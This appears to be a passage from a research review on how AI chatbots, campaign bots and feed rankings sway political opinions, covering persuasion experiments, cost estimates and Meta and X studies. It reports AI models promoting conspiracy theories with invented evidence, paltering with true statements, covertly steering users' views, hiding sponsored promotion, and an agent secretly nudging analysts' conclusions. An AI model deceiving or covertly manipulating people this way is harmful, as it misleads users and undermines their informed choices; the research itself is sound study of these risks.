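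The returns from adding claims seem to diminish. At 0.3 points per claim, 25 extra claims should have added 7.5 points, but the unrestricted AI beat the slowed-down version by only 4.2. People can also read only so much. The AI was already writing about 1,900 words in a quarter of an hour, over more than six replies of 294 words each, and an AI that wrote three times as much would probably lose its readers.

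The reason more claims persuade people is less clear. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering each item. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because people who are impressed by a list's length might learn to discount long lists, while people who have found a convincing argument have less reason to change their minds.

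Other experiments partly support the theory. When Lin and colleagues told their bots not to use facts or evidence, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. But Chen and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that such a ban may simply make a model worse at conversation. They also copied the information instruction, which had worked best in the British experiments, and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points with a plain instruction to 11.0 with the information one.

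Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for the techniques the chatbots used. Opinions changed most where a chatbot urged the person to do something specific, such as calling a state representative, and citing sources and numbers made no difference. This evidence is correlational, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems to be being persuaded. Claim density explains much of the difference between persuaders, but adding more facts does not make every model more persuasive.

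### Why false claims work about as well as true ones

Methods that made a model more persuasive often made it less accurate. In the 2025 British experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when its instructions stressed information and 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

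The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Someone in a live conversation has no time to check 37 claims, so a plausible false claim is as persuasive as a true one.

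In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the bots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to a press summary by Nature Asia (2025). The researchers had told the bots to stick to facts. An operator could therefore mislead one party's voters more than another's without intending to.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested deliberate deception by asking Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then having an AI argue for or against it. Fact-checks classified about nine in ten of the chosen theories as false. A version of GPT-4o without its safety training raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and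 about as effectively. People who had talked to the promoting AI also thought its arguments were stronger and that it had told them more new things, so an operator that misleads its users would not necessarily lose their trust.

Costello and colleagues then instructed the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of promoting a conspiracy theory fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations, the AI did not really try to promote the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. In the rest, it still raised belief by about 64% as much as the ordinary version had. It did this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by stressing suspicious details and leaving out the context. A fact-checker going through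 such a conversation line by line would find little to correct. Rand also warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote the theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a model that resists orders to deceive. But the company also controls the training and the system prompt, so this safeguard protects the public much better against outsiders who misuse the model than against the company itself.

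In these experiments, a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But this correction came within minutes, and the researchers told people that the AI had misled them. Few targets of a real campaign would get such a prompt and thorough rebuttal. People were also more cautious about sharing a theory publicly than about believing it. After an AI had argued against a theory, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting it on social media fell by 24 points. After an AI had argued for one, that proportion rose by at most 8 or 9 points, even with models that had greatly increased belief. False beliefs may therefore spread from person to person more slowly than the change in private opinion suggests.

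### Model size, training and personal data

In the 2025 experiments, ten times more computing power in training added only about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues believe are the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. This affects who can have persuasive AI, because a few rich companies would keep it to themselves if persuasive power came mainly from model size.

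The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for models anyone can download, but only about 0.6 points on average for the leading companies' models. With this method, a small version of Meta's Llama became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate the most successful past conversations had no clear benefit.

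This gives the companies that supply AI to campaigns less leverage. If a supplier refuses to serve one side, that side can make up for some of the loss by training a small model itself. It would need many recorded conversations and some technical skill, but much less money than it takes to build a leading model.

Giving AI models personal data about the people they were trying to persuade added little. Campaigns and consultancies have long promised to find the right message for each voter, and many people fear that AI will make this targeting much more powerful. Hackenburg and Margetts's 2024 paper, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive overall than its generic ones. In the 2025 experiments, models that knew a person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some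 cases also their age, gender, party and other details, were about 0.4 points more persuasive, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues also found no significant difference when their bots did not personalise their arguments.

Personal details may add little partly because a chatbot already learns what the other person thinks during the conversation and answers their objections. People may also differ less than advertisers suppose in what persuades them. These results come from short conversations and fairly basic personal information, so they do not rule out a larger benefit for an assistant that has talked to someone every day for years. Personal data could also help a campaign identify people who are still undecided, which these experiments do not measure.

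### Changing minds and getting people to act

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026 that conversations with an AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in a second. In the first study, the conversations also led people to give about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. People were also more willing to click a button repeatedly to earn the organisation money, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

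Where people felt they had learned a lot from the conversation, their opinions had moved further, but they were no more likely to sign. Of the eight strategies, letting the AI choose among all the techniques increased signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan exactly how they would act, at 21.2. Packing the conversation with facts increased signing the least, but still by 16.2 points.

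All eight strategies worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. This suggests that an organiser who has someone's attention would gain more from starting further conversations than from looking for the perfect technique. In the later donation experiment, the researchers told Claude to describe what each donation would achieve, because facts of that kind had done better in the petition experiments than facts about the issue.

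### How much of the effect lasts

How quickly persuasion fades determines how early a persuader can start. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained one month later. This is similar to the earlier experiment on tuition fees, in which about 38% remained after about five weeks.

The voter experiment in the United States gave a similar figure by a less direct method. Lin and colleagues contacted people again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of each person's initial change in candidate preference remained. But when they compared people who had talked to the pro-Harris bot with those who had talked to the pro-Trump bot, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The initial gap was only 2.9 points, and the sample was too small to reliably detect a third of that. The experiment is therefore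 consistent with lasting effects on presidential preferences but does not establish them.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from their contest between AI and humans, 5 to 10 months later (about ten for most people). The AI's effect on the 2,782 people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. When the researchers repeated the donation test about four and a half months after the original, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

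The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, so they had more freedom in how to analyse it. Still, people came back at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for those who did not return.

These figures fit together best if most of the effect disappears early and the small remainder fades slowly. A constant monthly rate of decay that left 14% of the effect after ten months would have left about 82% after one month, twice what the 2025 experiments found. If the effect had instead kept falling by about 60% a month, as it did in the first month of those experiments, almost nothing would have been left after ten. But the experiments used different models and issues, and nobody followed the same people at one month and again at ten.

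In the conversion chain, a conversation that moves opinions by 13 points would leave a shift of about 5 points after a month and about 2 points after ten months. This decay favours actors who can reach people in the last days before a vote or during a crisis, and those who can reach them repeatedly, as the operator of an everyday assistant can. Nobody yet knows whether a second or a tenth conversation on the same subject would rebuild the effect, add to it or bore people.

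### What paid volunteers can and cannot show

Because the researchers assigned people to conversations at random, the experiments are good evidence that the conversations caused the changes. They are also good evidence for comparisons, such as AI against debaters, since each side talked to the same kind of person. Some effects remained after many months, and some people gave their real names and email addresses to a petition, so it is unlikely that the changes came entirely from volunteers telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

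The main doubt is whether people would pay as much attention outside these experiments. Participants are paid to open the conversation, and most then read a long series of political arguments carefully enough to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this engagement may be hard to get at scale outside a paid survey, and the few trials in ordinary settings have found much smaller effects. Participants in the voter experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have put some on their guard, while others may have been more open to its arguments because they had agreed to take part.

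Volunteers may also respond differently from the rest of the population once the conversation starts. In the contest with human experts, the AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 participant groups examined, which were defined by age, politics and other traits. But all the participants were people who sign up for online studies. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. It is therefore difficult to say whether the effect will grow or shrink as more people rely on AI assistants.

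Most of these experiments gave one persuader about ten minutes, with no opposing persuader. Real voters also hear from the other side, their families and the news, and they are not paid to stay in the conversation.

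## Getting people to listen: attention, covert steering and requested advice

Outside a study, a political chatbot has to attract an audience. A campaign can buy attention with adverts and text messages. People already bring their own questions to everyday assistants, so the operator of one can slip political arguments into its answers or wait until users ask for political advice. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that some of these approaches work much better than others.

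### Eight weeks of covert steering

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert steering with overt persuasion in one preregistered experiment. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view they already held, without telling them it was doing so. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

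Eight weeks of covert steering moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from one overt conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, covert steering shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

The true effect of the covert steering may be zero, but the data are also consistent with an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which is only a third of the effect of the overt conversation. This assumes the three groups were equal in size, with about 1,050 people each, which gives a comparison between two of them a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that margin, and dropouts would widen it.

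There are two likely reasons for the gap. One is that the subject rarely came up. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, spreadsheet help and a holiday plan may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. If the covert arguments worked as well as the overt conversation whenever people saw them, an average of 0.034 would mean that only about one person in ten saw them. The other reason is that hidden arguments may be weaker, because a chatbot that has to fit its case into an answer about something else can make fewer claims, and claim density explains much of AI's persuasiveness. An operator could fix the first problem by choosing subjects people often ask about, but the second would be harder to fix without revealing the steering.

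*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, adds some evidence about conversations in which the subject does come up. Across all conversations, people moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the position of the model they talked to. Models instructed to argue for a side had a large effect. Ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth finding. This suggests that a model's accidental political lean does little harm in a single chat. It is weaker evidence about deliberate steering, because nobody had told the models in the informational conversations to persuade anyone.

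Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason not to expect a 21-point shift across a whole country. But the 1-point shift from covert steering already accounts for people who never raised the subject, so it should be compared with the effect of overt persuasion on everyone a campaign tries to reach. In Chen and colleagues' trial on Meta's platforms, about 0.9% of the people who saw an advert for a political chatbot had a conversation with it. If each conversation moved opinion by 21 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the advert would be less than 0.2 points. Covert steering that moved all of an assistant's users by 1 point would have about five times the effect, and the operator would pay nothing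 for their attention.

For example, a 1-point shift among the roughly 55 million American adults who search for information with chatbots would be about 550,000 people. That figure is probably too high. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, and the experiment steered each person against their own view, whereas an operator pushing a single position would waste some effort on people who already agreed. The overt conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of arguments people met in the first few weeks.

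The experiment tested one policy and one chatbot, which participants had used for two months at most. An operator could also have the assistant slant its choice of facts on dozens of subjects at once. Each shift in opinion would be small, but together they might change which party someone prefers. Testing a single policy can't settle whether that would work.

### The price of a conversation

A campaign that does not own an AI assistant has to pay for people's attention. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding people to talk to a chatbot. They estimated the cost per person who stays persuaded by dividing the cost of getting one person into a conversation by the share who would stay persuaded, which they put at 5%.

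| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same kind of advert, offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost only about five cents per conversation. With the first advert, almost all of the $3.68 total went on finding somebody willing to talk. Offering a dollar cut the advertising cost per conversation from $3.63 to 94 cents, but the gift cards used up most of the saving.

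These figures are a useful check on an MIT Technology Review essay, which estimated that AI could contact every American voter for less than $1 million. Spread over about 260 million adults, that is less than half a cent each. That may be enough to generate the messages, especially since models have become cheaper, but it leaves out the cost of getting anyone to read and answer them. At $3.68 per conversation, $1 million would buy about 270,000 conversations and persuade about 13,600 people.

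More money would not solve the problem, because the supply of willing people is limited. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. The Meta advert could in theory reach far more people, but Chen and colleagues warn that even their estimate of 57,000 votes may be an upper limit, because a university ran the advert and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

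Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading a voter with an ordinary video advert costs $100, more than with the chatbot, but they assumed that the video would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life while the chatbot kept all of it. If the video kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per voter persuaded. The chatbot would then cost roughly seven to ten times as much, even if it lost none of its effect outside the survey. The chatbot is cheaper only if the video keeps less than about 2% of its effect.

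An assumption of 1% is not absurd, since field experiments on campaign contact often find effects close to zero, but those findings are also a reason to discount the chatbot. People who choose to answer a chatbot are paying attention, so it may deserve a smaller discount than a video that viewers have to sit through. Newer models would help too. In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots changed opinions on college tuition about one and a half times as much as a campaign video did. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the $74 would fall to about $49, but the choice of discount changes the figure much more.

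### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters. The bots run on large language models like those behind ChatGPT, and campaigns give them approved material and instructions on how to talk to people. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the bots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

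Text messages reach people directly, so they are a good test of whether people will talk to a political chatbot they didn't ask for, and most won't. In one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to CBS News figures that Tadepalli cites. That means about 0.17% to 0.34% of the targeted voters stayed for at least an hour.

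If all 5,100 were as persuadable as the people in the 2025 survey, and 5% stayed persuaded, the campaign would gain about 255 votes. If only the people who stayed for an hour were that persuadable, it would gain between 26 and 51. Either gain could decide only an extremely close race. The reply rate may also overstate the bots' success, because a reply can be a request to stop sending messages. On the other hand, an hour of engagement is much longer than the conversations in most experiments, although with text messages it may mean a few replies spread over that time.

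The people who ran these bots wanted different things from them. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "pretty against AI". He used the bots anyway, in what was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, because he saw them as another way to make people feel heard. Aaron Sheeks, who runs Akillion, a company that supplies such bots, described them in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) as trained AI employees that can answer questions about police reform, education or taxes. They also collect data about what each voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages.

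A bot that persuades almost nobody could still tell a campaign which voters are undecided and which issues worry them, and the campaign could then send a human canvasser. Some people in the political texting industry expected the technology to revolutionise campaigning, while others told NPR that political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. Tadepalli sides with the sceptics and concludes that the approach did not work.

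### When the user asks for advice

An AI doesn't have to win a user's attention when the user starts the conversation and wants a recommendation. The clearest experiment on this is Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, which asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

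| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
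| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who noticed no bias count as zero in the accuracy figures. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only 14.6% of people noticed any promotion.

Putting the sponsored books first had little effect, and almost all of the increase came from what the chatbot said about them. Among people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book, about half switched to a sponsored one when the chatbot's purpose was not hidden, compared with about a quarter when it was. If concealment also halves the strength of political arguments, the result of the eight-week experiment would mean that about one participant in five met the hidden arguments, rather than one in ten.

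The participants seem to have liked the books they ended up with, which would give them little reason to look for bias behind their choice. They could give up their book for $1, and those persuaded by the chatbot kept theirs about as often as people who had used the search page. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

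People may also resist an AI less than they resist another person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many pilot participants said that an AI's position is fixed or that it can't really hold an opinion, so trying to change its mind seemed to have little point.

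This does not hold for every subject. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, it made no difference whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI, either immediately or five weeks later. Most Americans have probably heard arguments about immigration many times, while few have a firm view on the best time to exercise. Believing they are talking to a machine may matter most when people have no firm view on the subject.

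### Asking a chatbot how to vote

In autumn 2026 some Americans asked chatbots for political advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Several other voters told NPR that they used chatbots to research minor races with little news coverage, draw up tables comparing candidates, or check viral claims.

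Companies set some limits on this. ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote, but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep their answers politically neutral. The limits do not always hold. The day before the election, McQue reported that chatbots had gotten facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates to users.

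Johnson's conversation also shows how an answer can favour one side without any instruction to do so. When he asked about immigration in the Senate race, ChatGPT described Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record in some detail. It said it had found less detailed material about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and had avoided attributing standard Democratic positions to her without evidence. The answer was careful, but it still told Johnson more about Capito than about Fetty Anderson. In a county race, an assistant may have only a few web pages to work from, so a small change in its sources could change the whole answer.

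Choosing a candidate in such a race is like choosing a book in that the voter asked for help, knows little about the options and has to pick one soon. Someone who fills in a postal ballot with the chatbot open votes within minutes, so the advice's effect has almost no time to fade. The earlier voter experiments are consistent with this, since bots moved opinions far more on the little-known ballot measure about psychedelic drugs than on the choice between Harris and Trump.

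But unlike a catalogue of unfamiliar books, the ballot in many races shows each candidate's party, which is enough for most people to decide. Johnson told ChatGPT that he usually votes for Republicans unless they belong to Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement, and it would have been hard for a chatbot to change his mind without misrepresenting a candidate's politics. Voters may also care more about a public office than about a free e-book. The closest match to the book experiment is therefore a contest without party labels, such as many elections for judges and school boards, or a referendum on a technical question. A well-known policy or a presidential race is much more like the subject of the eight-week experiment.

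As a rough example, suppose 100,000 people vote for a county judge, and 5,000 of them ask the same assistant for advice. Half of those 5,000 would otherwise have voted for the candidate the operator opposes. If covert steering switched a quarter of these 2,500 people, as it did with the books, 625 votes would change sides, shifting the margin by 1,250 votes, or 1.25 percentage points. A quarter is probably too high for a vote, and nobody knows how many people ask about a typical local race. Still, an operator could affect hundreds of such contests at once with one change to its system.

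Chatbots that are eager to please may make it harder for an operator to push all its users in the same direction. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that supports the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". A chatbot that did this would reinforce existing views on both sides.

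### Why AI persuades more in studies than in campaigns

Several writers who accept the experimental results doubt that AI has much influence over politics in practice. Tadepalli argues that the studies make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen. They also trust the AI by default and read long, coherent paragraphs. He takes their willingness to take part as a sign that they do not hold their beliefs very strongly. He also points to the weak results of AI-made adverts and foreign influence operations, and asks why a technology available to every campaign and intelligence agency has had so little visible effect.

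Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including uses he would welcome, such as helping people to stop smoking.

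The low reply rates of the campaign chatbots support both of them, but they don't show that the experiments were wrong about AI's skill in conversation. If 1.7% of voters reply and the conversation moves them by 13 points, the average shift across all voters is about 0.2 points, which no opinion poll would detect. Large effects in studies are therefore compatible with small ones in campaigns. Tadepalli's evidence also mostly concerns unrequested messages. A voter who asks an assistant about a school board race has already given it her attention and may have no view to change, so neither of Simon's main obstacles applies to her.

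Linch shares the sceptics' doubts about AI's influence in practice, but thinks experiments may underestimate what the models can do. Ethical rules stop most researchers from letting an AI lie freely. Researchers in Zurich broke with that practice by secretly running GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Some accounts pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. In a test by OpenAI, contractors who rated written arguments had placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of the forum's users.

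Linch considers the Reddit experiment more realistic because it was dishonest, as real attempts at manipulation would be. The dishonesty does seem realistic. The two percentiles are hard to compare, though, because OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of arguments, while the Reddit figure reflects how often people said they had changed their minds. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory, but the forum's members had asked strangers to persuade them, so it did not have to overcome the campaign chatbots' difficulty in getting people to listen.

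The main reply to the sceptics is that the most worrying conditions remain untested. Newer models are one example. The contest with expert debaters and canvassers used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which companies have since replaced with stronger ones. But as long as fewer than one person in fifty replies, a stronger model would make a large difference to campaigns only if it were also better at starting conversations and keeping them going.

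Long relationships are a more serious possibility. Chen and colleagues think that chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel attached to them, but add that keeping people talking for so long would be expensive. It would be for a campaign, but the operator of a popular assistant already has such relationships with its users, many of whom pay for the service. The eight-week experiment is the best evidence so far that regular use does not make covert steering powerful, but its participants may not have developed the kind of trust that people place in an assistant they have relied on for years.

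Personal agents may matter even more, because they can influence a decision without having to argue for it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four decisions in the analysis on which experts could reasonably disagree, and for the final recommendation, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists did not know that it had been given a preference.

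Participants followed the agent on the four decisions 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference about the final recommendation moved that choice by only 17 points, which could be due to chance. But its preferences on all five choices together correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

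The sample is small, and choosing a statistical method is very different from choosing a party or deciding whether to obey an order. Herdağdelen and colleagues also can't tell whether the agent convinced people or they just went along with it. For an operator this may not matter much, because an official who signs an agent's draft has acted on its recommendation either way.

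## Feeds and search rankings: deciding what people see

The owner of a social media feed or a search engine can influence people by changing the order in which other people's posts and web pages appear. Unlike an operator who steers a chatbot, the owner doesn't need to produce any arguments. Researchers have tested this form of information control on Facebook, Instagram, X and search results, with findings that range from no effect to very large shifts in voting intentions.

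### How a ranking system orders posts

When someone opens a feed, the ranking system gathers posts it might show. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates the probability of each type of reaction to each post, such as the user liking, sharing or replying to it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company sets, adds the results into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

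Suppose a feed has three posts to rank, and it gives a like a weight of 1, a share 2 and a reply 1. The last column of the table shows what happens if the company raises the weight of a reply to 15.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Chance of a reply | Score (reply weight 1) | Score (reply weight 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.37 |
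| A newspaper's report on the budget | 10% | 2% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| An angry attack on a politician | 4% | 1% | 4% | 0.10 | 0.66 |

Under the original weights, the photo ranks first and the attack last. Any reply weight above 8 reverses the order. The change requires no new posts, and the company could truthfully say that it wanted more conversation. An owner can also target a source directly. If the system halved the score of every post that links to a newspaper, the budget report would fall from 0.16 to 0.08 under the original weights and rank below the attack.

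A political message works only if people stop to read it, and a chatbot usually needs a reply. A change to a feed's ranking weights needs neither, because it affects every session from the next time each user opens the app, including those of people who would never click on a political advert. Low engagement, which held back campaign chatbots, is therefore much less of a problem. The limit is how much political material there is to reorder. Around the 2020 election, posts linking to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook, according to Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

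### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta worked with academics on randomised experiments that changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. One of these, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. Iyer reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet these users' political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not differ significantly from those of people who kept the usual feed.

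Other experiments in the same project also found no detectable change in people's views. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. When researchers removed all reshared posts, the share of untrustworthy news fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, but beliefs did not detectably change. Removing political adverts for the six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on knowledge or polarisation, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

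These results are weaker evidence about a deliberate slant than they may seem. Each experiment removed a kind of content, or changed the order of posts, under a rule that applied to users of both parties. None pushed everybody's feed towards one candidate, as an owner seeking political power presumably would.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested a larger change, having people leave the platforms altogether, in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. The effects on polarisation, turnout and trust in the election were close to zero. People who left Facebook posted less about politics and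 signed fewer petitions online. They also knew less about recent news, though they may have become slightly better at recognising false stories.

Leaving Facebook may also have reduced Donald Trump's vote. Based on how participants said they voted, his share of the two-party vote was an estimated 1.16 percentage points lower among those who left. If deactivation had no effect, a shift this large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. But Allcott and colleagues tested many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, and the result narrowly missed the stricter threshold they had set in advance.

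An effect of that size could decide a close election. But it would be the effect of everything on Facebook, including friends, groups and adverts, so we can't infer from it how much the ranking contributed. Participants also had many other sources of political information. Those who left Facebook reported getting such information about 25 times a week, compared with 26 for the control group.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency settings

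Meta changed its ranking system while Guess and colleagues were comparing it with a chronological feed. In the weeks around the election, the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, measured how often Facebook users viewed articles from more than a thousand news outlets. They estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021. Guess and colleagues' experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so the usual feed contained less untrustworthy news than normal for more than half of it. Part of that feed's apparent advantage over the chronological one may therefore have been temporary.

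The original researchers replied that their results had always been about the ranking system in use at the time, and that their paper had warned readers about this. They said their overall conclusions still stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

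The criticism weakens claims about what Facebook normally shows more than it weakens the finding about attitudes. The emergency measures reduced untrustworthy content in the usual feed, which probably widened the gap in such content between the two feeds. Even this wider gap did not measurably change opinions in three months.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%. It found no measurable effects, even among the people who had seen the most of this content. But Meta was already limiting misinformation in those feeds. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), a commentary by the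 misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu. A source also counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it publishing misinformation twice, so the experiment provides little evidence about sources they missed.

### Switching X's ranking system on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on X without the platform's cooperation. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had previously used the chronological feed and about 3,760 the algorithmic one.

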